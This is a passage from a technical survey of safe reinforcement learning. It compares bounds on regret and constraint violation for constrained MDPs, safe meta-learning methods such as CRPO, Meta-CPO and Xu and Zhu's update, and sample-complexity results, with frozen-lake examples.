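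Stradi and colleagues measure positive violation, so safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. Over K episodes, their bounds on regret and positive violation are both of order √K + C, up to logarithmic factors, even if the agent does not know C. Here C is the total distance of each episode's average rewards and costs from the best fixed values, whereas a path length adds up the changes between consecutive episodes. If one cost rises permanently by 0.1 halfway through 10,000 episodes, the change adds 0.1 to a path length, but C is 500. The bound is therefore strong when episodes occasionally depart from a stable norm and weak after a lasting change. The transition probabilities must also stay fixed.

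Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that, when an adversary chooses the constraints, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear if regret is measured against the best policy that meets the constraints on average. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee in the adversarial case. Its regret is sublinear only against a fraction of the best achievable reward, and its violation bound allows cancellation.

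Two papers from 2026 study bandits, which are problems with a single state. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) gives dynamic regret and violation bounds of the best possible order without tuning to the drift. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) examines whether the guarantees can depend only on changes in the constraints, not the rewards. Tomashevskiy's (2026) survey of the wider field, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, still describes studies of safety under drift as limited in number.

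None of these results is a direct counterpart to the corrected bound, because they have no learned initial policy and no separate period of M updates. Their bounds improve with task similarity only if successive tasks are close or departures from a stable norm are rare. If a very different task arrives every 1,000 episodes, the average regret in Ding and Lavaei's bound stays at the same level however many tasks the agent has seen, even if the same two tasks keep alternating. A learned initial policy can at least adapt to how often each of the two occurs. However, these bounds count the reward and cost of every episode during learning, whereas the TAOG and TACV count only the policy the agent returns at the end of each task.

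## What the violation bound counts and what it leaves out

Because the TACV averages signed violations, safe tasks could in principle offset unsafe ones. Khattar and colleagues' proofs rule this out for returned policies, but they do not limit how much the agent violates the constraint while learning or how large the violation can be on a single unusual task.

### Signed and positive violation

The proofs bound the violation on each task before averaging. The violation on task t is at most the single-task bound Uₜ. Because Uₜ is a sum of positive terms, this inequality still holds if we count the violation as zero when a task ends below its threshold. The average violation counted this way therefore has the same bound as the TACV, under the same condition that CRPO's tolerance on each task matches that task's own bound.

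The positive version gives more information about individual tasks. If the average positive violation is at most 0.01, no more than one task in ten can end with a violation of 0.1 or more, whereas a signed average of 0.01 does not guarantee this.

Errors could also cancel within a task, because CRPO returns a randomly drawn policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, criticise guarantees for mixture policies because a single policy may badly violate a constraint that holds on average over the draw. CRPO avoids this problem for costs, because every policy it can draw has passed the cost test. But its reward guarantee holds only on average, so a robot that draws an early policy may earn much less reward than the bound suggests.

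### Violations during learning

The TACV excludes the policies at cost steps because they failed the test. There can be many of these policies, since Khattar and colleagues guarantee only (½ − κ)M reward steps, which is 40 out of 100 when κ = 0.1. If the policies have an expected cost of 0.6 at the other 60 steps and 0.3 at the 40 reward steps, the returned policy is exactly at the threshold, but the average expected cost during learning is 0.48. CRPO has to run each policy to estimate its action values, so the falls during learning are real unless it learns in a simulator.

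In the simulations of Xu and colleagues, too, CRPO violated the constraints early in training, before its costs settled very close to their limits.

None of the theorems bounds the total violation during learning, but their proof comes close to doing so. With an exact critic, adding up the M steps gives

Σ [ J₀(π*) − J₀(πₘ) ] + Σ [ Jᵢ(πₘ) − Jᵢ(π*) ] ≤ KL₀/α + 2αM|S||A|/(1 − γ)³,

where the left-hand sum runs over the reward steps, the other sum runs over the cost steps, and πₘ is the policy at step m. The published proof then replaces each term for a cost step with η, the least it can be, which discards the size of the violations.

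Keeping these terms gives a bound that neither paper states. Since π* meets the threshold, the total excess cost at the cost steps is at most the right-hand side plus any surplus reward that the policies at reward steps earn over π*. A safety margin ξ limits this surplus. Mixing a policy that exceeds the threshold by at most η with one that has margin ξ, using weights in the ratio ξ to η, gives a policy that meets the threshold and so cannot earn more than π*. The surplus is therefore at most η/((1 − γ)ξ) per step.

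Each reward step adds at most η to the violation. With α and η of order 1/√M, the total positive violation over M updates is therefore of order √M/ξ, or 1/(ξ√M) per update. With several constraints, this bound covers all of them only if the agent always lowers the most violated one. Starting closer to π* also reduces the total if α and η are set to match.

Each update needs somewhat more than M critic iterations, so M updates take roughly N = M² interactions. If we count a policy's violation once for each interaction it generated, the total is of order M√M = N^(3/4).

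### Unusual tasks

Suppose the average divergence D² is 0.1 and the floor ϱ on action probabilities is 0.01. A task whose optimal policy always takes actions that the initial policy almost never takes has a divergence of log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6. The shared learning rate makes the two terms of the single-task bound equal for a task with divergence 0.1. On the unusual task, the term that depends on the start is 46 times larger and the other is unchanged. Its bound is therefore

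(4.6 + 0.1)/(0.1 + 0.1) = 23.5

times the typical one. With its own best learning rate the ratio would be √46 ≈ 6.8, but the meta-learner chooses the rate before it has seen the task.

The average divergence can be low even when one task is far from the initial policy. If one task in 46 has a divergence of 4.6 and the rest have none, the average is 0.1, and the bound on the TACV is the same as if every task had a divergence of 0.1. With that average, at most about 2% of tasks can be this far from the initial policy, but they may be the dangerous ones. Suppose the robot has learned from experience to go right from its starting tile with probability 0.97, and a new lake has a hole to the right of that tile. On non-slippery ice, the robot falls on its first move in 97% of its early attempts, compared with 25% if its initial policy were uniform.

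The tolerance η determines what can go wrong on such a task. If η is as large as the theorem requires, the returned policy may exceed the threshold by 23.5 times the typical amount. If η stays at its typical value, no returned policy exceeds the threshold by more than η, assuming an exact critic. But the theorem no longer guarantees a good reward, and the agent may end the task with no policy to return. Returning no policy may be the better failure for a safety-critical system, since an operator can at least see it.

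### Expected cost and single episodes

Even zero violation on every task would limit only the expected cost. A policy with a cost of 0.3 in every episode has the same expected cost as one with a cost of 30 in one episode out of a hundred and zero in the rest. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of 0.3 limits the chance of an episode with a cost of 30 or more to 1%, but doesn't rule it out.

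Constraints on single steps, as in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, remove part of this problem. They require only that some policy is safe from the starting state, and the learner need not know that policy. However, the paper measures violation by the mean cost of each action in each state, so an action with a rare but very large cost can still satisfy the constraint.

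### Total violation in single tasks

Research on single tasks has dealt with learning-time violation more directly. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni and colleagues define two kinds of regret over K episodes, one that allows error cancellation and one that counts only positive differences. Later papers call these *weak* and *strong* regret. The paper has algorithms of both kinds:

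- Two methods solve a linear program before each episode, using optimistic estimates of the task. Their strong regret is of order √K for both reward and constraint violation.
- A dual and a primal-dual method adjust a penalty on cost and need less computation per episode, but their √K bounds are for weak regret only.

The paper left open whether penalty methods could also achieve sublinear strong regret. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) proved a strong regret bound of order √K for a dual method, but the method requires a lot of computation. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) credits Ghosh and colleagues with a bound of the same order for a primal-dual method, but Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out that this algorithm needs exponential running time.

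Their own regularised primal-dual algorithm is efficient and has strong regret of order K^0.93. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves this to √K, also with an efficient policy-optimisation method. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) makes the total violation nearly constant by aiming below the threshold, with a margin that shrinks as k^(−1/6) in episode k. Over K episodes these margins add up to order K^(5/6), so the agent may give up a lot of reward.

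The agent needs prior knowledge to avoid violations altogether. Müller, Alatur and colleagues note that an agent in an unknown task cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) therefore assumes a known policy whose cost is a known amount below the threshold. Its algorithm chooses only among policies that satisfy the constraint under pessimistic cost estimates. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation to large state spaces with linear structure, and its agent falls back on the known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

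The table gives the growth of total violation, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Total violation over K episodes | Average after a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, Efroni and colleagues | √K, signed | 0.001, signed |
| Linear programming, Efroni and colleagues | √K | 0.001 |
| Regularised primal-dual, Müller, Alatur and colleagues | K^0.93 | 0.38 |
| *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation* | √K | 0.001 |
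| *Near-Constant Strong Violation* | nearly constant | about 0.000001 |
| *Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation*, with a known safe policy | 0 | 0 |

A strong bound also limits the number of unsafe episodes. If the total positive violation over a million episodes is at most 1,000, then at most 10,000 episodes (1%) can exceed the threshold by 0.1 or more. The same calculation with K^0.93 gives 3.8 million, which is more than the total number of episodes, so at this length the bound doesn't limit how many are unsafe.

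The algorithm does better in practice than its bound. Müller, Alatur and colleagues tested it on randomly generated tasks with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. Changing the standard method's learning rate made its swings faster or slower but no smaller. The regularised method's swings died down, but its parameters had been tuned by experiment. With the values from the theorem, the benefit of regularising takes many episodes to appear.

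### Using one of these methods inside each task

To benefit from a learned initial policy, a replacement for CRPO needs a bound that depends on that policy, preferably in its largest term. The linear-programming methods plan from scratch before every episode, so they have no initial policy to improve. The meta-learner would have to give them something else, such as estimates of the transition probabilities.

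The analysis of Müller, Alatur and colleagues does include the starting point. It tracks Φ, the sum of a visit-weighted KL divergence from the optimal policy of the regularised task to the current policy and half the squared distance between the current penalties and their best values. The initial value Φ₁ has the right form for a meta-learner's loss, but its influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ in each episode, where η is here the step size and τ the strength of the regularisation. With the paper's settings, ητ is of order K^(−6/7). Over all episodes, the starting point contributes a term of order K^(6/7)·√Φ₁, which grows as about K^0.86, so a better one leaves the K^0.93 growth unchanged. It could still help in practice, since the two powers differ by a factor of only 2.7 at a million episodes.

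In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, the start adds a term of order √K to the regret. The paper bounds 2Φ₁ by

2H log A + m(4H/ξ)²,

where H is the number of steps per episode, A the number of actions, m the number of constraints and ξ the safety margin. For the lake, with six steps, four actions, one constraint and a margin of 0.3, the policy's part is 16.6 and the penalty's part is 6,400. The second figure is a worst case, but it suggests that a meta-learner for this method should learn the initial penalty as well as the initial policy.

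Lu and colleagues work in the same discounted setting as CRPO and prove guarantees for the final policy, so no policy has to be drawn at random. To get within ε of the optimal reward and of every threshold, their primal-dual method needs on the order of ε^(−5) policy-gradient evaluations, or ε^(−3.5) from a good initial policy. For ε = 0.01 these are 10 billion and 10 million, before constants. The corresponding rate of Müller, Alatur and colleagues, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, is ε^(−10). The good initial policy comes from first solving, to high accuracy, an unconstrained problem with a fixed penalty on cost. Experience on earlier tasks might supply such a policy with less computation. The returned policy would then be more dependable, but a guarantee for the final policy alone does not limit violations during training.

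Khattar and colleagues leave meta-learning with zero violation to future work. The zero-violation methods above require a policy that is known, before the task begins, to stay below the threshold by some margin. A meta-learner for these methods would therefore have to supply an initial policy that is already safe on the new task, even if another policy is closer to the optimum.

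## Proofs of safety at every step of adaptation

An agent that starts with a safe policy must also stay safe as it adapts. Three papers propose methods meant to ensure this, which differ mainly in what the agent must know about the new task.

### Constrained updates inside meta-learning

Cho and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, combine MAML with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a single-task method that limits both the size of an update and its estimated cost. Their tasks come from a distribution. Each round of their algorithm, Meta-CPO, works as follows:

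1. On each sampled task, the agent makes several CPO updates from the shared initial policy. Each update maximises a linear estimate of the reward among nearby policies whose estimated cost is within the threshold.
2. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the agent ignores the reward and only lowers the cost.
3. The meta-learner averages the rewards and costs of the adapted policies over the tasks and improves the initial policy with a CPO update of its own.

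The last operation needs the derivative of each adapted policy with respect to the initial policy. This derivative is difficult to compute because the adapted policy is the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. Cho and Sun get it by differentiating the equations that the solution must satisfy.

Their theoretical result is that the initial policy never gets worse from one round of meta-training to the next. They use a standard bound, which guarantees that an update gains at least its predicted improvement minus a penalty for its size, so small enough updates help on every task. They then assume that the new initial policy performs at least as well as the adapted policies do on average.

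This is false in general. Suppose "right" is the best action on half the tasks and "down" is the best on the other half, and the best action earns 1 while the other earns 0. If adaptation raises the probability of the best action from 0.5 to 0.6 on each task, the adapted policies earn 0.6 on average. But any one policy used on all the tasks that chooses between the two actions earns 0.5 on average, because what it gains on one half of the tasks it loses on the other.

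Cho and Sun apply the same argument to costs, so the gap also affects the safety claim. They acknowledge that their implementation can compromise the guarantee because it replaces the KL divergence with the ordinary distance between parameters to keep the computation manageable.

Ni and Kamgarpour say the method guarantees that the adapted policy is safe on the test task, but not that exploration is safe. Even the first claim seems too strong, because a linear estimate of cost can be too low. The meta-learner's constraint also applies to an average over tasks, so a safe result on one task can offset a violation on another.

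### An update that stays below the threshold

In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu replace the linear estimate with an upper bound on the cost. Their guarantee holds only if the meta-policy φ, from which the agent starts, is safe on the new task.

The update uses the *advantage* A(s, a), which is the action value Q(s, a) minus the average action value of the current policy in state s. We can predict how much a new policy π would change the reward by averaging the advantages of its actions over the states that φ visits and dividing by 1 − γ. We call this prediction g₀(π) and the same prediction for the cost g_c(π).

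The prediction is not exact, since π may visit different states from φ. Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation*, had already bounded the error for tasks without constraints. The bound is a constant times Δ(π), the average of KL(π | φ) over the states that φ visits. With a bound of the same form for the cost,

J₀(π) ≥ J₀(φ) + g₀(π) − λ₀Δ(π),

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(φ) + g_c(π) + λ_cΔ(π).

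The constant λ₀ is 2γwA_max/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest possible advantage, and λ_c is the same expression with the largest cost advantage in place of A_max. In the 2024 paper, w is 1 divided by the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state.

Adaptation then repeats three operations:

1. The agent obtains the advantages and the expected cost of its current policy on the new task.
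2. Among the policies whose upper bound on cost is at most d, it picks the one with the highest lower bound on reward.
3. It makes this its current policy.

Xu and Zhu prove that the update always has a solution, that the new policy is safe, and that it earns at least as much reward as the old one. A solution always exists because the update can keep the current policy, whose predicted changes and divergence from itself are all zero. The new policy is safe because its true cost is no higher than its upper bound, which is at most d. Its true reward is no lower than its lower bound, which is at least the old policy's reward. The next update therefore also starts from a safe policy, so the same argument applies.

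The solution also has an explicit formula:

π(a | s) ∝ φ(a | s) · exp( (A(s, a) − u A_c(s, a)) / η ), with η = (1 − γ)(λ₀ + uλ_c).

Here A_c is the cost advantage, and u ≥ 0 is the weight on cost, which the agent finds by solving a small dual problem. With several constraints, each cost has its own weight. Unlike a CRPO update, this one combines reward and costs. The formula also reduces the computation needed for meta-training. Xu and Zhu's 2024 method inverts a matrix of second derivatives (a Hessian) to find how the adapted policy depends on the meta-policy. The 2025 method is "Hessian-free" because it uses the formula instead.

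The safety comes from taking very small steps, as a calculation not in the papers shows. Both the numerator and the denominator of the exponent grow with the largest advantages, so these cancel. Whatever the rewards, the costs and the price u, the exponent is between −x and x, where

x = (1 − γ)/(2γw).

The frozen lake has 16 tiles, so the smallest share of time is at most 1/16. If w has the same meaning as in the 2024 paper, it is therefore at least 16, and with γ = 0.9, x is at most 0.0035. One update can then change the ratio between two actions' probabilities by at most 0.7%. The robot needs at least 659 updates to get from a uniform choice on some tile to going right with probability 0.97 and in each other direction with probability 0.01. The proof would not cover larger steps, which would be more practical.

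The constant w is also infinite if some policy never visits some state, so attempts on the lake must again be able to start on any tile.

### How variation between tasks enters the bound

The guarantee so far concerns safety and steady improvement. How good the policy is after adaptation depends on the meta-policy. Xu and Zhu choose the meta-policy to maximise the average reward after one update, while keeping its own expected cost at most d + δ on every task in the distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour describe the training procedure as a gradient method that always works on the task with the largest current violation.

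The resulting theorem has a buffer β, which the designer chooses between 0 and 2λ_cR. Here R measures the variation between tasks in the worst case, and Var measures it on average. The slack δ is set to 2λ_cR − β. After one update from the best meta-policy:

- the average reward is at least that of the best policies that stay β below each task's threshold, minus 2λ₀Var;
- on every task, the expected cost exceeds the threshold by at most 2λ_cR − β.

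With β = 0, the agent is compared with the true optimum, but the bound allows a violation of up to 2λ_cR. Setting β = 2λ_cR removes the violation but compares the agent with more cautious policies. If this buffer is larger than the largest safety margin on some task, no such policy exists for that task. The claim of safety throughout adaptation therefore applies only when β = 2λ_cR, where δ is zero.

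The following argument gives matching constants and shows what R and Var have to measure. Adaptation starts from a shared policy ψ, and π* is the best policy for a given task that stays β below the threshold d. The prediction error is at most λ_cΔ in either direction, so the predicted cost of π* is at most d − β + λ_cΔ. The update's upper bound adds another λ_cΔ. If Δ is at most R on every task, π* is within the update's limit of d + δ. The update could therefore have chosen π*, so the policy it does choose has at least as high a lower bound on reward, which is at most 2λ₀Δ below the true reward of π*. Averaging over tasks gives the theorem, with Var as the average of Δ and R as its largest value.

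Var is thus close to the task similarity D² of Khattar and colleagues. Both average the divergence from the tasks' best policies to a shared policy, but Var weights states by the shared policy's visits, and its comparison policies keep the buffer. Dividing the divergence by four halves the bound of Khattar and colleagues in the long run, but divides the 2λ₀Var term in this bound by four. But their bound falls as the agent makes more updates on a task, while this one covers a single update. Further updates cannot make the policy worse, but the theorem gives no rate of improvement.

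The worst-case measure R makes the safety guarantee sensitive to rare tasks. In the earlier example, where right is best on 99% of tasks, the start with the lowest average divergence has a divergence of 4.6 on the rare tasks, and that value would set the buffer for all the other tasks too.

The argument also requires ψ to be a permitted meta-policy, with an expected cost of at most d + δ on every task. A policy halfway between the tasks' best policies may not qualify. Suppose each lake has a hole either to the right of the starting tile or below it. The robot chooses once between going right, going down and staying put. If it chooses right and down equally often, it falls in half of all attempts. With a limit of 0.3, a safe starting policy can choose each direction with probability at most 0.3 and must otherwise stay put. Ignoring the buffer, its divergence from a policy that always chooses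 the direction without the hole is at least −log 0.3 ≈ 1.2, compared with 0.693 for the even split.

As with the bounds for CRPO, the constants are large. On the lake, a fall counts for at most 1 toward the safety limit, so with w = 16 the constant λ_c is 2,880 and strict safety needs a buffer of 5,760R. The limit is only 0.3, so the comparison policies can exist only if R is below about 0.00005, which means that the same policy is almost optimal on every lake. The guarantee of safety at each update does not depend on R, so it holds even when the bound on reward is vacuous.

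The theorem also assumes that the meta-training problem is solved exactly. Xu and Zhu's 2024 analysis includes an extra term for imperfect training, which shrinks as the number of training iterations grows. This term depends on the assumption that a meta-policy with a small gradient is close to the best one.

### Whether the test task must be known

Ni and Kamgarpour say that Xu and Zhu's safety guarantee assumes the test task is known. This is a fair reading of the theorem, because the update uses the current policy's exact advantages and exact expected cost on the new task, which an agent can compute only if it knows the task's transition probabilities, rewards and costs.

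The algorithm needs only quantities that describe the current policy, not the whole model of the task. The agent can estimate these quantities by running that policy, as in Xu and Zhu's 2024 method. Collecting the data is safe as long as the current policy is safe, but there is no proof that the updates remain safe when the estimates contain errors.

Such a proof looks possible for the safety claim. Errors in the advantages do fairly little harm when steps are small. On the lake, with x = 0.0035, an error of up to 0.1 in every cost advantage changes the predicted cost by at most about 0.0035. The current policy's expected cost must be estimated more accurately, because any error in it carries over in full to the predicted cost. By Hoeffding's inequality, the agent needs about 15,000 attempts to be 95% sure that the true probability of falling is at most 0.01 above the observed frequency.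 It could then lower its threshold by the possible error. Steady improvement would be harder to guarantee, because the gain from one small update can easily be smaller than the error in measuring it.

An agent that knows the task also doesn't have to spend attempts identifying it. In the earlier example, the lake has a hole either to the right or below. If the limit on falls is lowered to 0.01, a meta-policy that is safe on both kinds of lake can go right in at most 1% of attempts and down in at most 1%. A robot that knows which lake it is on has the correct advantages immediately, but one that has to estimate them needs at least 50 attempts on average to make a move that tells the lakes apart, and would never make one if the limit were zero.

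The proof's more basic requirement is that the meta-policy is safe on the new task. The training constraint covers every task in the distribution, but in practice only a sample can be checked. If a finished policy meets the safety limit on 299 fresh tasks in a row, we can be 95% confident that it fails on at most 1% of the distribution. On a task where it fails, the proof does not apply, and the update may have no solution.

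### Masking unsafe actions

*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, by Yuan, Xu and Zhu, presents masked Follow-the-Last-Parameter-Policy, a method that leaves the learned policy unconstrained and then uses a mask to reduce the probability of unsafe actions. The tasks form a *Markov chain*, meaning that the probabilities for each task depend only on the previous task. Between tasks, the meta-learner uses a learned rule, the *parameter policy*, to choose the meta-parameter for the next task. It treats this choice as a separate reinforcement-learning problem in which the tasks are the states and the meta-parameters are the actions.

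A rule that chooses the initial policy based on the last task can exploit patterns that a fixed initial policy cannot. Suppose right and down are each the best action half the time, but the best action switches after 90% of tasks. The best fixed initial policy has an average divergence of 0.693. Favoring the action that was not best on the last task can reduce this to 0.325. The usual bounds on dynamic regret are weak here because the path length of the best initial policies is large, even though the changes are easy to predict.

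The claim of sample efficiency concerns this outer problem. Each task yields only one example of a meta-parameter and its result, so the meta-learner uses an off-policy algorithm, which can keep learning from results obtained under earlier policies. The paper's abstract gives no rate for the improvement, so the claim cannot be compared with the √T and log T bounds in the earlier sections.

The strength of the safety claim depends on how small the remaining probability of an unsafe action is. If that probability is 0.1% at each step, a robot that crosses the lake in six moves has about a 0.6% chance of taking at least one unsafe action. Over 1,000 steps, a more typical length for a simulated running robot, the chance is 63%. To keep it below 1%, the mask must reduce the probability per step to about 0.001%.

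Any such mask must also distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones before the agent tries them. On non-slippery ice, this requires knowing which neighboring tiles are holes, and the location of the holes is a large part of what makes each lake a new task. This information could come from a sensor or from a model of the robot and its surroundings. For a moving robot, the mask must account for more than the next step, because an action that is harmless in itself can still lead to a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

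### What each promise requires

Li and colleagues address both the problem of looking ahead and the problem of not knowing the task. They criticise methods that adapt the policy's parameters, including those of Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu, because such methods represent uncertainty about the task only indirectly. Their agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible task, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation.

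The safety value of an action is the probability, given the current state and belief, that the agent stays safe forever after taking it. Suppose the robot stands on the starting tile and does not know whether the hole is to the right or below. If its belief assigns equal probability to both, going right has a safety value of at most 0.5. If its belief assigns 99% probability to the hole being below, the value can be as high as 0.99, although the robot and the lake are the same.

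The best achievable safety value satisfies a recursive equation. If the current state is unsafe, the value is zero. Otherwise, it is the best value from the next state and belief, averaged over what the agent might observe next. Li and colleagues prove this for exact beliefs over finitely many tasks. Their practical algorithm replaces the exact belief with a learned neural encoding, so the theorem describes what the algorithm approximates.

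To keep learning stable, they also use a discounted version, which is the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time. Discounting can make a policy look safer than it is. With a failure chance of 0.1% after each step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted value from a safe state is about 0.91, although the robot is certain to fail eventually.

The table compares the methods by what the agent needs to have on the new task.

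| Method | Information about the new task | What the theory promises |
|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | Data from policies that may violate the limit | A bound on the returned policies' average violation |
| Cho and Sun | Estimated gradients and costs, also from policies that may violate the limit | Steady improvement in meta-training, by an argument with a gap |
| Xu and Zhu | An initial policy that is safe on the task, and exact advantages and costs for each policy | Every policy meets the limit on expected cost |
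| *All-time safety* | Which actions are unsafe in each state | Unsafe actions are rare at every step |
| Li and colleagues | Correct prior probabilities for the possible tasks | An equation for the highest achievable probability of staying safe |

The stronger guarantees all require the agent to have information before it takes any risk. Khattar and colleagues' method requires the least because its agent may learn that a state is unsafe by entering it. Xu and Zhu's agent may enter unsafe states only as often as the limit on expected cost allows, and a mask is supposed to make even the first entry unlikely. Among these methods, Xu and Zhu's has the clearest proof of safety during adaptation, but the proof does not establish how many real interactions an agent needs when it has to identify the task from data.

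## Sample-complexity proofs: covering the task distribution, and a matching lower bound

Ni and Kamgarpour prove an upper bound on the number of real interactions an agent needs when it does not know which task it faces. Their agent prepares in a simulator by storing a good policy for each of a limited number of reference tasks, plus one policy that is safe on all of them. On the new task, it starts with the safe policy and gradually shifts to a stored policy that earns more reward.

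### The method without constraints

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides the starting point, an algorithm for unconstrained tasks. In training, the agent collects policies until nearly every task in the distribution has a near-optimal policy among them, and it records the reward that each policy is expected to earn. On the new task, it runs the policy with the highest recorded reward. It keeps this policy as long as the average reward matches the recorded value, and otherwise discards it and tries the next one.

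Suppose the agent has stored two policies with recorded rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. If the first earns 0.9 on the new task, the agent can keep it without identifying the task. If it earns only 0.3, the agent discards it after enough attempts to rule out bad luck. The policy that suits the new task has an accurate record, so the agent is very unlikely to discard it. Any policy the agent tries earlier has a recorded reward at least as high, so the agent loses reward only until it notices that a record is wrong.

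Let C be the smallest number of tasks whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes. Ye and colleagues prove that the regret over K episodes is of order √(CK) + C, up to logarithmic factors. Without training, the usual bound is √(|S||A|HK) for episodes of H steps, so training helps when C is smaller than |S||A|H. If the tasks' probabilities fall off exponentially, C grows only as log K.

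They also prove that no method can improve on √(CK) for every distribution. For example, suppose there are C equally likely tasks, each with a single state and the same C actions, and a different action is best on each task. The agent then has to try the actions one by one, even if it knows the complete list of tasks.

Another of their theorems limits how much training can help in the long run. They construct a family of tasks on which even exact knowledge of the distribution lowers the regret by at most a factor of 16 once K is large enough. The information from training is fixed, but the agent needs more precision as K grows, so nearly all of that precision eventually has to come from the test task itself.

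### Distance, covering number and simultaneous margin

With constraints, the agent cannot simply try a stored policy, because a policy that is safe on one task may be unsafe on another. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore build their reference set from whole tasks. They define the distance between two tasks as the largest of four numbers:

- the largest difference in reward for any state and action;
- the largest difference in cost for any state and action;
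- the difference between the distributions of starting states;
- the largest difference between the distributions of next states for any state and action.

The distance between distributions here is *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a robot slips to one particular neighboring tile with probability 0.10 on one lake and 0.12 on another, and otherwise lands where it aimed, the total variation between the two lakes is 0.02.

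Small distances matter because differences accumulate over many steps. If two tasks are within a distance r, the expected reward or cost of any policy differs between them by at most Lr, where

L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.9, L is 190. According to a check that is not in the paper, this constant is slightly too small for costs when the starting states also differ. That difference can add as much as 2/(1 − γ), or 20, which raises L to 210.

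The *covering number* C is the smallest number of reference tasks needed for a newly drawn task to lie within r of at least one of them with probability at least 1 − δ. It extends the C of Ye and colleagues to continuous families of tasks, such as robots with different friction. For a Gaussian distribution over d task parameters with standard deviation σ, C grows as (σ/r)^d, which is exponential in the number of parameters.

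The remaining quantity is the *simultaneous safety margin* ξ. The simultaneous Slater condition requires a single policy whose expected cost is at least ξ below the threshold on every task. This can be much stricter than requiring a margin on each task separately. Suppose a robot must move either right or down, and one of the moves costs 1, but which one varies between tasks. With a threshold of 0.6, each task has a policy with a margin of 0.6, but the best single policy chooses each move half the time and has a margin of only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, no single policy is safe on both kinds of task. This example doesn't show whether real families of tasks have a policy that is safe on every task.

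### What the agent prepares in training

Training has five steps:

1. The agent samples N tasks, starting with N = log²(1/δ)/δ².
2. It selects reference tasks one at a time, always taking the one with the most uncovered tasks within r. It stops when at most a share 3δ of the sample remains uncovered.
3. It checks whether the sample is large enough for this coverage to carry over to new tasks. If not, it doubles N and starts again.
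4. It finds a near-optimal policy for each reference task. This policy may exceed the threshold by up to r.
5. It finds one policy with margin ξ on all the reference tasks, for example with the training method of Xu and Zhu. For each reference task, it records the reward and cost of both the task's own policy and the shared safe policy.

The agent ends up with at most 2C log(1/δ) reference tasks, and a new task lies within r of one of them with probability at least 1 − 6δ. On such a task, the records for the nearby reference task are wrong by at most Lr, and the safe policy still has a margin of at least ξ − Lr. At least one stored policy also comes within

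4Lr · (1 + 1/(ξ(1 − γ)))

of the best achievable reward. The safety margin appears here because the best policy for a neighboring task may cost slightly more than the new task allows. By the mixing argument that earlier limited CRPO's surplus, a small relaxation of the threshold is worth more reward when the margin is small.

### How the agent moves away from the safe policy

On the new task, the agent picks the stored policy with the highest recorded reward as its *candidate*. It runs a mixture policy that uses the candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise. α starts at zero.

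The agent compares the average reward and cost of its attempts with the values recorded for the same mixture. If either differs by more than chance and the known errors in the records can explain, it discards the candidate and starts again with the next one at α = 0. If both agree for long enough, it raises α. It stops raising α when the remaining share of the safe policy is of order r. At the end it returns an even mixture of all the policies it ran, which is safe because each of those policies was safe.

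### Why every mixture is safe

A mixture's margin is the weighted average of its parts,

(1 − α) × (margin of the safe policy) + α × (margin of the candidate),

and the agent does not know the candidate's margin on the new task. Take ξ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and ignore errors of order r. Costs lie between −1 and 1 per step with a threshold of zero, so the worst possible margin is −1/(1 − γ) = −10.

For the first increase, the agent assumes the worst about the candidate. It also counts on only half of the safe policy's recorded margin, which is 0.5. With α = 1/21, the mixture's margin is then at least

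(20/21)(0.5) − (1/21)(10) = 0.

The mixture is therefore safe even if the candidate incurs the maximum cost at every step.

Attempts with this mixture give the agent evidence about the candidate's cost. When they agree with the records, the agent can conclude that the mixture's margin is at least half the recorded one. It also knows the safe policy's margin approximately, which is the value at α = 0. Because the margin is a straight line in α, these two values limit how low it can be for a larger α. The agent raises α to the point where this lower limit reaches zero, which gives

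new α = 3α/(2 + α).

This formula multiplies the odds α/(1 − α) by 1.5. The odds are 1 to 20 after the first increase, so α passes 0.5 at the ninth and 0.99 at the twentieth. Each mixture provides the evidence that the next one is safe, so by induction all of them are. This holds even if the candidate does not suit the task. The agent then loses time and reward, but the mixtures stay within the limit.

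The evidence for each increase takes

32 log(4K/δ)/((1 − γ)²v²)

attempts, where v is the recorded margin of the current mixture. In the case worked out below, this is about 94,000 attempts with the safe policy before the candidate gets any weight. The best policies often use up the whole cost allowance. With such a candidate, v shrinks in proportion to 1 − α, so an increase from α = 0.9 takes 100 times as many attempts, or about 9.4 million. The agent loses little reward in these later attempts, because it is mostly running the candidate.

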